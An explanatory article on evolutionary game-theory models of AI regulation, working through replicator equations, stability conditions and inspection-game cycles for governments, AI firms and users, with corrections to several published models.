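# Evolutionary game models of AI regulation with governments, AI firms and users

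## What do these models describe, and where do they come from?

Evolutionary game models of AI regulation are small systems of equations that track how AI firms, their users and regulators adjust to one another. Researchers, most of them in China, began applying these models to generative AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They want to know what behavior the three groups settle into, and which fines or subsidies would lead to a better outcome.

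Complying with regulation costs firms money, such as for checking a chatbot's answers or encrypting what people type into it, and enforcement costs regulators money. Users gain from a sound product and lose from a bad one, and which they get depends on what firms and regulators do. Each party's best choice therefore depends on what the others do. A firm has little reason to spend on safety if nobody inspects and customers come anyway, but customers may stop coming if they suspect the firm is neglecting safety.

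### Players, payoffs and shares

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and payoffs. A payoff is the number a party receives for a given combination of the three parties' choices. It may stand for money, reputation or convenience, all on a single scale. Three parties with two strategies each produce eight combinations, so a complete model needs twenty-four payoffs. Authors usually write these as letters and use numbers only in simulations.

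*Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical game of this kind. Firms produce either real or false information. Real information costs a firm C₁ to produce, and earns a market return R₁ when users adopt it and a reward F when regulators enforce. False information costs nothing to produce, but the firm loses reputation worth L₁ when users adopt it and pays a fine of αF when regulators enforce. A user who adopts the information pays C₂, gains V₁ if it is real and loses V₂ if it is false. A user who doesn't adopt it loses L₂ by missing something useful. A regulator that enforces pays C₃ and gains a general benefit B, plus R₂ when users adopt real information. A regulator that doesn't enforce loses D.

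Much of a model's content lies in choices such as who pays the rewards and who keeps the fines. In Li and colleagues' model, the regulator does neither. *A combined approach of evolutionary game and system dynamics* (Yao, Zhang and Deng, 2025), a study of privacy, counts subsidies as government spending and fines as government revenue. Keeping the fines gives a regulator a financial motive to look for offenders.

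These models treat each party as a population rather than a single actor. Let x be the share of firms that comply, y the share of users that trust or adopt, and z the share of regulators that enforce. A corner is a state in which each population is unanimous, such as (1,1,1), where all firms comply, all users trust and all regulators enforce. Some authors, including Yao and colleagues, instead treat the shares as probabilities, such as the probability that *the* government opts for strict regulation. The algebra is the same, but the explanation for it has to change, because imitation needs several regulators who can watch each other, and a country may have only one. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) partly avoid this difficulty in *Trust AI Regulation?* by pointing out that governments may delegate enforcement to private audit firms, which have their own profits to consider.

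### Imitation in place of calculation

Classical game theory assumes that players know the payoffs and choose by reasoning about what the others will do. Evolutionary game theory began in biology, where players are not expected to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that social scientists usually take "evolution" to mean cultural change. The theory appeals to them because it assumes less rationality and describes change over time, while classical theory describes only end points. In the version that Alalawi and colleagues use, agents copy members of their own population who are doing better, and they need neither full rationality nor complete information.

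The assumption that players imitate one another is plausible for users, who pick up habits from friends, and for small firms that watch the market leader. It is less plausible for a ministry, or for a large laboratory with a legal department that can work out the expected cost of a fine. *Both eyes open*, a 2023 model of AI companies and regulators, grants in a footnote that it is debatable whether classical game theory would fit the market for future AI systems better, and defends the evolutionary approach as a useful first approximation.

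### The replicator equation

Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker put the idea of imitation into an equation in 1978. The replicator equation is the rule that a strategy's share in a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. Suppose complying firms earn a and the others earn b. The average firm then earns xa + (1 − x)b, and the rule gives

dx/dt = x[a − xa − (1 − x)b] = x(1 − x)(a − b).

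The speed of change is the share, times the remaining share, times the payoff difference. The product x(1 − x) is largest when the population splits evenly and falls to zero when everyone or no one uses the strategy. This fits imitation, which needs both people to copy and people who have yet to copy them. It also means that a strategy nobody uses can never return, however high its payoff would be. Alalawi and colleagues therefore let agents occasionally switch at random in a second version of their model, which has finite populations.

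The payoffs a and b depend on what the other two populations do. In Li and colleagues' game, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Party | Payoff from complying, adopting or enforcing | Payoff from the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | yR₁ + zF − C₁ | −yL₁ − zαF |
| User | xV₁ − (1 − x)V₂ − C₂ | −L₂ |
| Regulator | xyR₂ + B − C₃ | −D |

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate one step. For firms, R₁ = 4, F = 2, C₁ = 4, L₁ = 2 and α = 1. For users, V₁ = 4, V₂ = 3, C₂ = 1 and L₂ = 1. For regulators, R₂ = 2, B = 1, C₃ = 2 and D = 1. At the start, a fifth of firms comply, half of users adopt and half of regulators enforce.

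A complying firm earns 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 and a non-complying firm earns −1 − 1 = −2. Compliance therefore earns 1 more, and x grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16. Because most of the information is false, users who adopt earn −2.6, while those who stay away earn −1, so y falls at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.4. Regulators who enforce earn 0.2 more than those who don't, so z rises at a rate of 0.05. After 0.1 units of time, x has gone from 0.2 to 0.216, y from 0.5 to 0.46 and z from 0.5 to 0.505.

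Repeating the calculation for firms shows that the advantage of compliance has dropped from 1 to 0.78, because users have been leaving faster than regulators have been stepping in. Whether firms start to comply before the users have gone depends on later steps, which a computer can calculate in the same way. The unit of time is arbitrary and could be a month or a decade.

### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

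A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party could gain by switching alone. It is strict if any party that switched alone would lose. With the numbers above, the corner (1,1,1) is strict because a firm that turned to false information would see its payoff fall from 2 to −4, a user who left from 3 to −1, and a regulator that stopped enforcing from 1 to −1.

The opposite corner, (0,0,0), is a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one. A firm that alone complied would do worse, as would a user who alone adopted, but a regulator gets −1 whether it enforces or not. If a few regulators began enforcing, selection would not reduce their number. Biologists wanted a stronger concept than Nash's because of ties like this.

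John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) into wide use in 1973. An ESS is a strategy that rare alternatives cannot invade once it is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the exact condition. With π(s | t) as the payoff of strategy s against strategy t, σ is an ESS if, for every other strategy μ, either π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), or the two are equal and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ). In other words, an invader must earn less against incumbents than an incumbent does. If they earn the same, the invader must earn less against other invaders than an incumbent does. Every strict Nash equilibrium meets this condition. Some games have no ESS, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard example.

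This definition assumes one population whose members meet each other. In the regulation models, a firm meets a user and a regulator but never another firm, so the formula does not apply directly. The authors still use the name for any corner that is asymptotically stable, meaning that the system returns to it after any small disturbance.

### From pollution control to generative AI

The three types of player in these models come from environmental economics. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship among Government, Enterprise, and Public in Environmental Governance*, modelled Chinese enterprises that control their pollution actively or passively, a government that supervises actively or passively, and a public that may or may not take part by reporting polluters, petitioning, going to the press or suing. The government is tempted to supervise passively because strict supervision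 holds back local firms, which counts against the local government's performance. Chen and colleagues justified the evolutionary method by arguing that all three parties have limited information and find good strategies by trial and error. They also ran a statistical analysis on data from 30 provinces for 2009 to 2018.

Their equation for polluting firms has the same form as Li and colleagues' equation for AI firms. With x, y and z as above, the polluting firm's payoff difference is z times the sum of a subsidy and a fine, plus y times a sum of terms that depend on public participation, minus the net cost of cleaning up. The AI firm's payoff difference is z times the sum of a reward and a fine, plus y times the sum of market return and lost reputation, minus the cost of real information.

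The third player's role changed as these models moved from pollution to AI. In the 2019 model, the public monitors factories but cannot avoid their pollution. Zou, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring an Efficient Evolutionary Game Model for the Government–Enterprise–Public*, criticized earlier work for limiting the public to supervision. In their game, the public chooses whether to buy products with a carbon label, firms choose whether to develop low-carbon technology, and the government chooses whether to carry out its policy duties. Because this public can decline to buy, it resembles the users in AI models. Games about digital products also existed by then. *A Regulatory Game Analysis of Smart Aging Platforms Considering Privacy Protection*, from May 2022, lists earlier privacy games between patients, medical software vendors and government, and between government, app stores and apps.

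China then introduced rules for generative AI that involve the same roles. On 10 July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other central bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. The official text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), covers services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. It does not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers carry the legal responsibility of a content producer, may not collect unnecessary personal information, and must stop and remove illegal output when they find it. Users may complain to the authorities, who may carry out inspections and require providers to explain their training data and algorithms.

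The Measures are less specific about money than the models are. Article 21 sets no scale of fines. It refers the authorities to existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, it provides for a warning, public criticism and an order to correct the problem. A provider that refuses to comply, or whose case is serious, can have its service suspended. The Measures also don't promise payments to firms that comply, only general support such as public platforms for training data and shared computing power. Modellers therefore have to take values for the fine and the reward from other sources or assume them.

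The Measures remain in use. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, counts 1,245 generative AI services that had completed the required filing by the end of October, and 955 applications, built on models already on file, that had registered with local offices. "The share of firms that comply" therefore refers to a sizeable group, although filing does not guarantee later compliance. The local offices also make it possible to think of more than one regulator.

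Several of the Chinese models borrow the Measures' terms for service "providers" and "users". Examples are *生成式人工智能虚假信息协同共治研究* (Guo 郭, Wei 卫 and Liu 刘, 2024), on disinformation, and *何以实现生成式人工智能技术的安全治理?* (Ma 马 and Wang 王, 2026), on safety in general. Yao and colleagues also name specific actors, with the Cyberspace Administration and the police on one side and products such as Doubao, Kimi and DeepSeek on the other. A second line of work, which includes that of Alalawi and colleagues, developed mainly in Britain and took the European Union's rules as its point of reference. It also includes *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), in which agents run by language models play the three roles.

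| Study | Date | Problem | Firms choose | Users choose | Regulators choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alalawi and colleagues | March 2024 | General safety | Safe or unsafe development | Trust or not | Enforce or not |
| Guo and colleagues | 2024 | Disinformation | Join in shared governance or not | Join in shared governance or not | Join in shared governance or not |
| *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* | April 2025 | General safety | Safe or unsafe development | Trust or not | Enforce or not |
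| Yao and colleagues | April 2025 | Privacy | Improve privacy protection or not | Disclose personal data or not | Strict or lax regulation |
| Ma and Wang | April 2026 | General safety | Govern actively or not | Use the service compliantly or not | Strict regulation or not |
| Li and colleagues | August 2026 | Disinformation | Real or false information | Adopt or not | Regulate or not |

The users' column covers three different kinds of user. Li and colleagues treat the user as a customer, Yao and colleagues as a source of data, and Ma and Wang as a possible offender, who may use the service for prohibited purposes and whom the provider can punish. This last treatment has a basis in the Measures, which oblige providers to warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law with their services. A high y therefore means trust in one model and good behaviour in another, so a result about users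 in the first need not hold in the second.

Other models include different parties. *Evolutionary game analysis of stakeholder privacy management in the AIGC model* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out users and splits the industry into providers of large language models and companies that offer applications, both facing a privacy regulator. *Both eyes open* also leaves out users and places AI companies in a market of regulators. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) keeps all three parties and adds commentators, from whom users learn what developers and regulators have been doing. In most of the other models, users respond to the average behaviour of firms, which they know without having to gather or buy information.

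## How does a model get from payoffs to a stable outcome?

The misinformation game of Li and colleagues is small enough to solve by hand, and the method is typical of the field. The modeller averages the payoffs, writes one equation for each party, and then tests which corners are stable.

### From payoffs to equations

A firm faces four situations, depending on whether its user adopts the information and whether its regulator enforces. The last column of this table shows what the firm gains by producing real instead of false information.

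| Users and regulators | Real information | False information | Gain from real information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt, enforce | R₁ + F − C₁ | −L₁ − αF | R₁ + L₁ + F(1 + α) − C₁ |
| Stay away, enforce | F − C₁ | −αF | F(1 + α) − C₁ |
| Adopt, don't enforce | R₁ − C₁ | −L₁ | R₁ + L₁ − C₁ |
| Stay away, don't enforce | −C₁ | 0 | −C₁ |

Weighting the last column by the probability of each situation, such as yz for the first, gives the firm's average gain, which is the first bracket below. With the corresponding gains for users and regulators, the replicator equations are:

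dx/dt = x(1 − x)[y(R₁ + L₁) + zF(1 + α) − C₁]

dy/dt = y(1 − y)[x(V₁ + V₂) − V₂ − C₂ + L₂]

dz/dt = z(1 − z)[xyR₂ + B + D − C₃]

The sign of each bracket determines whether a share rises or falls. The reward F and the fine αF enter only as their sum, so a firm responds to a reward of 4 and a fine of 2 the same way as to a reward of 2 and a fine of 4. The users' bracket does not contain z, so regulation affects users only by changing what firms do. The regulators' bracket grows with xy. Regulators therefore gain most from enforcement when firms are already honest and users already trust them, and they gain nothing extra when there are more offenders.

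### The test at the corners

At a corner, every x(1 − x), y(1 − y) and z(1 − z) is zero, so the shares don't change. Li and colleagues use the Jacobian to test whether the system would return to a corner after a small disturbance. The Jacobian is a three-by-three table of how each rate of change responds to a small change in each share. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. If all of them have negative real parts, the disturbances die out and the corner is asymptotically stable.

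Corners make this calculation easy. The entries off the diagonal, such as x(1 − x)(R₁ + L₁), are all zero there, and the eigenvalues are simply the three entries on the diagonal. For firms that entry is (1 − 2x) times the bracket, which equals the bracket itself when x = 0 and the bracket with its sign reversed when x = 1. At (1,1,1) all three eigenvalues are negative if

F(1 + α) + R₁ + L₁ > C₁,

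V₁ + L₂ > C₂,

B + D + R₂ > C₃.

The first inequality holds when the reward, the fine, the sales and the protected reputation are together worth more than the cost of providing real information. The second holds when accurate information and the avoided loss from missing out are worth more to users than the cost of adoption. The third holds when the regulator's benefits and avoided losses exceed the cost of enforcement.

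Applying the test to all eight corners gives the following conditions.

| Corner | Firms | Users | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | always met | V₂ + C₂ > L₂ | B + D < C₃ |
| (0,0,1) | F(1 + α) < C₁ | V₂ + C₂ > L₂ | B + D > C₃ |
| (0,1,0) | R₁ + L₁ < C₁ | V₂ + C₂ < L₂ | B + D < C₃ |
| (0,1,1) | F(1 + α) + R₁ + L₁ < C₁ | V₂ + C₂ < L₂ | B + D > C₃ |
| (1,0,0) | never met | V₁ + L₂ < C₂ | B + D < C₃ |
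| (1,0,1) | F(1 + α) > C₁ | V₁ + L₂ < C₂ | B + D > C₃ |
| (1,1,0) | R₁ + L₁ > C₁ | V₁ + L₂ > C₂ | B + D + R₂ < C₃ |
| (1,1,1) | F(1 + α) + R₁ + L₁ > C₁ | V₁ + L₂ > C₂ | B + D + R₂ > C₃ |

The row for (0,0,1) corrects an error in Li and colleagues' paper, which gives the third eigenvalue as C₃ − B − D − R₂. It should be C₃ − B − D, because R₂ is multiplied by xy in the regulators' bracket, and xy is zero at this corner. The published condition is too lenient. With B + D = 9, R₂ = 2 and C₃ = 10, for example, it classifies the corner as stable, although a regulator there loses money by enforcing and would stop. None of the paper's simulations depends on the error, because B + D alone exceeds C₃ in every run said to end at this corner.

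A second slip is in the description of the run that illustrates (0,1,0), which appears to swap firms and users. According to the text, the share of firms producing real information rises to 1 while users and regulators fall to 0 along nearly identical paths. But with the paper's parameters, the users' bracket in the equations is 4x + 2, which is always positive, so users go to 1. The two shares that fall together are those of firms and regulators, whose brackets are −4.75 and −4.5 at the starting point.

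The table also casts doubt on one of the paper's main conclusions, that neither regulation nor market incentives can curb misinformation alone. At (1,1,0), firms tell the truth without enforcement, and this corner is stable if sales and reputation outweigh the cost of real information and if enforcement is expensive enough. Market incentives can therefore be sufficient in this model, but whether they are in reality depends on the sizes of R₁ and L₁, which the model does not specify.

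### What the test really checks

Each eigenvalue at a corner is what one party would gain by switching strategy alone. At (1,1,1) the firms' eigenvalue is C₁ − F(1 + α) − R₁ − L₁, which is the first entry in the last column of the firms' payoff table with its sign reversed. If it is negative, a firm that alone switches to false information would lose. A corner with three negative eigenvalues is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium. A reader could find all the stable corners from the payoff table without using differential equations.

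The connection also holds beyond this model. Weibull's textbook *Evolutionary Game Theory* (1995) states that, for any number of populations with fixed payoffs, a state is asymptotically stable under the standard replicator equation if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Weibull credits the harder half of the result, that only strict Nash equilibria can be asymptotically stable, to Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund (1988) and to Klaus Ritzberger and Klaus Vogelsberger (1990). *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, a working paper by Ritzberger and Weibull (1993), already treated the equivalence as known, and *On the evolutionary selection of sets of Nash equilibria* (Balkenborg and Schlag, 2007) called it well established for pure combinations of strategies.

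The theorem excludes every state in which some population is split, because each population's bracket omits that population's own variable. The firms' bracket, for example, contains y and z but not x, because firms deal with users and regulators and not with each other. If a disturbance raises x slightly above a resting value, the firms' incentive stays the same, so any correction has to come through the other two populations.

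Weibull makes this exact using Liouville's formula. Dividing all three equations by x(1 − x)y(1 − y)z(1 − z) changes the speed of movement but not the paths. After the division, the equation for each share no longer contains that share, so by the formula the movement preserves volume. A small cloud of starting points can stretch or bend, but its volume cannot shrink to zero, as it would have to around an asymptotically stable point.

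Li and colleagues reach part of this result with a shorter argument. At an interior equilibrium all three brackets are zero, so the diagonal of the Jacobian is zero. The eigenvalues therefore add up to zero and cannot all be negative. The paper introduces this point as "asymptotically stable" and then correctly rules it out. It does not discuss rest points where one population is unanimous and the other two are split. The theorem shows that these cannot be stable either, but they matter for another reason, shown in the example below.

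The result requires payoffs that do not change with the state of the system, so it does not cover a fine that rises with the number of offenders. It also assumes that members of the same population do not affect one another's payoffs, as competing AI firms surely do. Finally, it depends on the rule of imitation. Weibull describes a variant in which growth depends on the payoff difference relative to the population's average payoff, and there a split state can attract nearby states. Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, likewise note that split states that are unstable under the replicator equation can be stable under other dynamics.

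In games with no strict Nash equilibrium, the shares of players using each strategy never settle at a stable point. So Ritzberger and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal-Form Games*, looked for stable sets of states. Such a set might contain every state in which all regulators enforce, whatever firms and users do. A model can then predict that regulators will keep enforcing without predicting how many firms comply.

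### Is a stable corner an ESS?

The ESS was originally defined for a single population, but using the term for a stable corner in a model with several populations is defensible. Selten (1978), in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts*, studied contests between animals in different roles, such as owner and intruder. Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in a handbook chapter on evolutionary game theory, credit the version published in 1980 with the first proof that a pair of strategies in such a contest is evolutionarily stable only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Weibull extends the equivalence between evolutionary stability and strict Nash equilibrium to any number of populations. In regulation models with fixed payoffs, "ESS", "asymptotically stable" and "strict Nash equilibrium" all describe the same states.

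The choice of ESS definition matters when there are ties or split populations. Dubey and colleagues compare several definitions for two populations. One requires newcomers to do worse than incumbents in both populations, another compares total payoffs across the two, and a third requires newcomers to do worse in at least one. All of them accept every strict Nash equilibrium, but the first can also accept a corner where one party is indifferent, even though the system may drift away from it and not return. Authors who report an ESS in such a case need to say which definition they used. Extending the concept to three or more populations is harder when members of the same population also interact, and Cressman and Apaloo call it "a difficult problem".

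Li and colleagues also misspell "evolutionarily stable strategy" as "evolutionary stable strategy". D. C. Y. Li (2023), in *The semantics of stability*, counted this misspelling in Google Scholar results for 1973 to 2022. Its share rose, with a Kendall's tau of 0.57 (p < 0.001), where 1 would mean an unbroken rise and 0 no trend. A comparable error, "evolutionary conserved protein", showed no trend. In the JSTOR library, the misspelling was more common in economics and the social sciences than in biology. D. C. Y. Li argues that it makes searching harder and may suggest a strategy that keeps evolving. These figures do not show how many authors misapply the concept itself.

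Readers of policy papers are more likely to be misled by the word "stable". A stable outcome can be bad, and other stable outcomes may be possible. In Li and colleagues' model, the corner where firms produce false information and users stay away can be an ESS under the same parameters as the corner where everyone behaves well.

### Two stable outcomes under the same rules

As an invented example, let F = 4, α = 0.5, C₁ = 10, R₁ = 5 and L₁ = 3 for firms, V₁ = V₂ = 5, C₂ = 4 and L₂ = 3 for users, and B + D = 11, C₃ = 10 and R₂ = 4 for regulators. The eigenvalues are −4, −6 and −1 at (0,0,1) and −4, −4 and −5 at (1,1,1), so both corners are stable. The other six corners are not. The system's starting point determines which of the two stable corners it reaches.

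| Party | Bracket | All shares start at 0.5 | All shares start at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 8y + 6z − 10 | −3 | 1.2 |
| Users | 10x − 6 | −1 | 2 |
| Regulators | 4xy + 1 | 2 | 3.56 |

Starting from 0.5, the shares of honest firms and adopting users fall while the share of regulators who enforce rises. Enforcement cannot reverse the decline because, even if all regulators enforce, firms gain from honesty only when more than half of users adopt, and users gain from adopting only when more than 60 percent of firms are honest. Both shares are at or below these levels and falling, so the system ends at (0,0,1), with full enforcement, false information and no users.

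From a start at 0.8, all three brackets are positive, so each share rises. No bracket shrinks when another party's share grows, so all three stay positive until the system reaches (1,1,1). A start at 0.7 also leads there, after a brief dip in compliance, but a start at 0.6 leads to the bad corner. The surface that divides the two sets of starting points passes through (0.6, 0.5, 1), where firms and users are both indifferent. This unstable point is one of the partly split rest points that the corner test does not check.

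Stronger incentives can make the bad corner, (0,0,1), unstable. This happens once F(1 + α) exceeds C₁ = 10, which at α = 0.5 means a reward above about 6.7 and a fine above about 3.3. The good corner is stable once F(1 + α) exceeds 2, so both corners are stable between 2 and 10. The "critical threshold" that a paper reports after many simulations is often an inequality like these, solved for one parameter.

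In one experiment, Li and colleagues varied α between 1 and 10 for several values of the market return R₁, with F = 2, L₁ = 8 and C₁ = 20. Under their other settings, users always end up adopting and regulators always end up enforcing, so firms comply in the long run exactly when R₁ + 8 + 2(1 + α) > 20. The thresholds for α can be calculated from this inequality without running the simulation, and they are 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5 for R₁ = 2, 3, 4 and 5.

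### What the simulations add, and what they can miss

Simulations are useful for finding what the inequalities cannot determine, such as which of two stable corners the model reaches from a given starting point. Most of the paper's simulations cannot be used for this because they start with all three shares at 0.5. This did not change the reported final outcomes, since only one corner is stable in each of those runs. With parameters that make two corners stable, however, using a single starting point would hide one of the outcomes. Starting at 0.5 also assumes that half of all firms already comply when the policy begins.

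In a final experiment, Li and colleagues tried other starting points to check that these did not determine the results. They gave each party an initial share of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 and ran all 64 combinations under four settings. Every run ended at (0,0,1) under the two weaker settings and at (1,1,1) under the two stronger ones. But the settings correspond to F(1 + α) = 2, 4, 11 and 22, and with the paper's other parameters both corners are stable only when this value is strictly between 4 and 10. The experiment therefore did not test the range in which the starting point could have determined which corner a run reached.

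Inside that range, the outcome can depend on the starting shares. With F = 2 and α = 3, for example, F(1 + α) is 8, and the model goes to (0,0,1) if all shares start at 0.2 but to (1,1,1) if they all start at 0.8. The paper's finding that weak incentives produce a bad outcome from any start, and strong ones a good outcome from any start, holds for the values tested but not for those in between.

Using a single starting point can also distort a sensitivity analysis. In the invented example, a simulation that starts at 0.5 still ends in the bad corner when F(1 + α) is raised from 6 to 9, while one that starts at 0.8 ends in the good corner even when F(1 + α) is cut to 4. Two researchers who start the same model at different points could therefore correctly compute very different minimum fines.

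The equations also determine how fast the shares change. Near the bad corner of the example, the share of honest firms shrinks at a rate of 4 per unit of time. Raising F from 4 to 7 makes that corner unstable, but the share then grows at a rate of only 0.5, so recovering from one unit of time in decline takes eight units. If 1 percent of firms are honest when the reform begins, with hardly any users left and all regulators enforcing, the share needs about ten units of time to reach 60 percent, the level at which users start to return. Many of the paper's simulations stop after ten units and treat the final state as the equilibrium, so by that method this reform would look like a failure.

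Once the system has reached the good corner, however, F could return to 4 without making that corner unstable. A temporary increase in F can therefore have a permanent effect, which comparing the stable corners before and after would not reveal. This depends on the parties reinforcing one another's good behavior. If regulators instead relax when firms improve, the shares may cycle.

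## When does compliance last, and when does it come and go?

Whether compliance lasts depends mainly on what regulators gain from enforcing once every firm complies. In Li and colleagues' misinformation game, compliance raises regulators' gain from enforcing, so compliance can last. Alalawi and colleagues assume the opposite in their model of AI safety, and then change it in two ways.

### Regulators with nothing to gain

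In the baseline version, a firm that develops its AI safely pays c_P. A regulator that enforces pays c_R, plus a further v when it punishes an unsafe firm whose product users have adopted, and that firm loses u. Users gain b_U from a safe product and εb_U from an unsafe one, with ε below zero if the unsafe product does net harm. The regulator receives funding b_R whenever users adopt, whether or not it enforces. The replicator equations are:

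dx/dt = x(1 − x)[yzu − c_P]

dy/dt = y(1 − y)b_U[x + ε(1 − x)]

dz/dt = z(1 − z)[−c_R − y(1 − x)v]

The bracketed term in the regulators' equation is always negative, so enforcement dies out. Firms then have no reason to pay c_P, and compliance dies out too. If unsafe products still benefit users, they stay and the system ends at (0,1,0). Otherwise they leave and it ends at (0,0,0). A larger fine u cannot prevent this, because it affects only firms, and only while regulators enforce the rules. The assumption fits a government that hires private auditors and cannot tell the careful ones from those that cut corners.

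### Rewards for catching violators

Suppose the government pays regulators for each unsafe firm they catch. If s is this reward minus the cost v of punishing, the regulators' bracket becomes −c_R + y(1 − x)s. Regulators now gain from enforcing when there are enough violators. But when all firms comply, there is nobody to catch and the bracket is −c_R again, so no reward, however large, can make (1,1,1) stable.

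Alalawi and colleagues ran simulations with c_P = 0.5, u = 1.5, c_R = 0.5 and s = 1.5. If all users trust, the equations reduce to:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1.5z − 0.5)

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1 − 1.5x)

Compliance rises while more than a third of regulators enforce, and enforcement rises while fewer than two-thirds of firms comply. If half of regulators enforce and half of firms comply at the start, both shares rise at first. Once compliance passes two-thirds, regulators find too few violators to make enforcement worthwhile, and some stop enforcing. When enforcement drops below a third, more firms cheat, which eventually makes enforcement worthwhile again.

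The shares circle the point x = 2/3, z = 1/3 without approaching it. The product x²(1 − x)z(1 − z)² stays constant along each path, so each path is a closed loop. If both shares start at one half, compliance swings between about 43 and 86 percent and enforcement between about 14 and 57 percent. If instead only a fifth of firms comply at the start, compliance swings between about 18 and 97 percent.

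Here each starting point has its own loop, so a single shock, such as a scandal that frightens firms into compliance, can permanently change the size of the swings. The 2024 preprint calls this a stable limit cycle, but a stable limit cycle would draw in nearby paths. The preprint also lists (1,1,0) as stable when unsafe AI is harmful and u exceeds c_P, although a firm there would save c_P by cheating, since nobody enforces the rules. Its formula for enforcement at the interior equilibrium omits c_R. Neither of these last two errors changes the equations behind the simulations.

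Each share returns to its starting value over a full loop, so the bracketed term in its equation must average zero. Long-run average enforcement is therefore c_P/u, and long-run average compliance is 1 − c_R/s.

| Change | Average compliance | Average enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fine u doubled to 3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Compliance cost c_P doubled to 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Net reward s doubled to 3 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
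| Enforcement cost c_R halved to 0.25 | 5/6 | 1/3 |

Doubling the fine halves enforcement and leaves compliance where it was. Only the regulators' own costs and rewards change average compliance.

These figures assume that users keep trusting, which they always do if unsafe products still benefit them. If unsafe products are harmful, trust recovers from a small loss as long as ε is above −2, because users then still gain on average over the loop. But (0,0,0) is also stable whenever ε is negative, and in three of the six simulations that Alalawi and colleagues show, trust never becomes established and the system ends there.

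### Why a larger fine may not raise compliance

This is a version of the inspection game, in which inspecting is worthwhile only if some are cheating and cheating is worthwhile only if few are inspecting. Spengler contrasts two views of it. Gary Becker's economic theory of crime recommended a maximum penalty and minimum detection effort. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in 1989 that this works only if the chance of detection doesn't depend on the crime rate. If inspectors respond to the crime rate, a higher penalty first deters offenders, then inspectors check less, and the crime rate returns to its old level. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating a rational opponent like a force of nature "the Robinson Crusoe fallacy".

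Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis debated the argument in *Crime and Punishment* (1990). William Bianco thought the game should be repeated, and Peter Ordeshook thought two players were not enough. Bianco's objection partly applies to the AI models too. Their populations adjust over time, but a regulator doesn't remember which firm cheated last year, so it cannot punish a second offense more heavily. Ordeshook's objection matters even more here, because adding users who react to regulators can change the result, as shown below.

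The result also depends on whether the regulator can commit to an inspection rate before firms choose. If it could, any rate above c_P/u would make every firm comply. With the numbers above, that means inspecting just over a third of the time, or just over a sixth if the fine doubles, so a larger fine would save money without weakening compliance. But the commitment is hard to keep once there are no violations left to find. With or without commitment, the fine has to exceed c_P, or firms would not comply even under full enforcement.

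Who receives the fine also matters. In the example, the fine of 1.5 and the regulators' net reward of 1.5 are separate payments. If the fine itself were the reward, doubling it would raise average compliance from 2/3 to 5/6 and cut average enforcement from 1/3 to 1/6. If regulators instead kept their reward of 1.5 but had to pay 0.5 to each complying firm they inspected, inspection would become less attractive and average compliance would fall to 1/2. Yao and colleagues' privacy model contains both effects, because the government keeps the fines and pays the subsidies.

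*Encouraging compliance* (2014), a laboratory study of fines and bonuses, starts from the same two predictions. In its inspection game, standard theory predicts that fines for breaking the rules reduce violations, while bonuses for obeying the rules increase violations. The study reports that fines were effective in the experiment. This supports fines as a deterrent, but it doesn't contradict Tsebelis, whose argument concerns fines that leave the inspector's own payoff unchanged.

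### Penalties that rise with the violation rate

A common remedy for cycles is to make penalties heavier when violations are more frequent, such as by setting the fine at u(1 − x) instead of u. In the example with trusting users, this changes the firms' bracket to u(1 − x)z − 0.5 and leaves the regulators' bracket the same. If u is above 1.5, compliance therefore still comes to rest at 2/3, and enforcement at 1.5/u.

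With u = 3, half of regulators enforce at the rest point. The eigenvalues there are about −0.17 ± 0.24i, so the shares spiral back to that point after a disturbance. They return because, unlike in the model with fixed payoffs, the fine falls as more firms comply, which slows the rise in compliance.

The linked fine removes the swings but requires more enforcement. At the rest point, a third of firms are violating, so the actual fine is only 1. Keeping firms at 2/3 compliance therefore takes three times as much enforcement as a fixed fine of 3 would need on average. Regulators also still have little interest in policing a compliant industry.

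*Multi-Stakeholder Agile Governance Mechanism of AI Based on Credit Entropy* (2025) applies a more elaborate version of this remedy to a game between government, AI firms and third-party auditors, who may check firms properly or take bribes to approve them. The scheme scales subsidies and penalties by "credit entropy", a measure of how uncertain a party's compliance is. In the linear version, the government multiplies each penalty by 1 − F, where F is 0 when nobody complies and 1 when everyone does. In the nonlinear version, it adds a second penalty that grows as the other party's compliance falls.

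In the paper's model, compliance by firms and auditors fluctuates without these schemes, while the government keeps supervising. Linear schemes quickly damp the fluctuations but leave the system in an unsatisfactory state that larger incentives do not improve, which resembles the result for u(1 − x). Under nonlinear schemes, firms and auditors end up complying.

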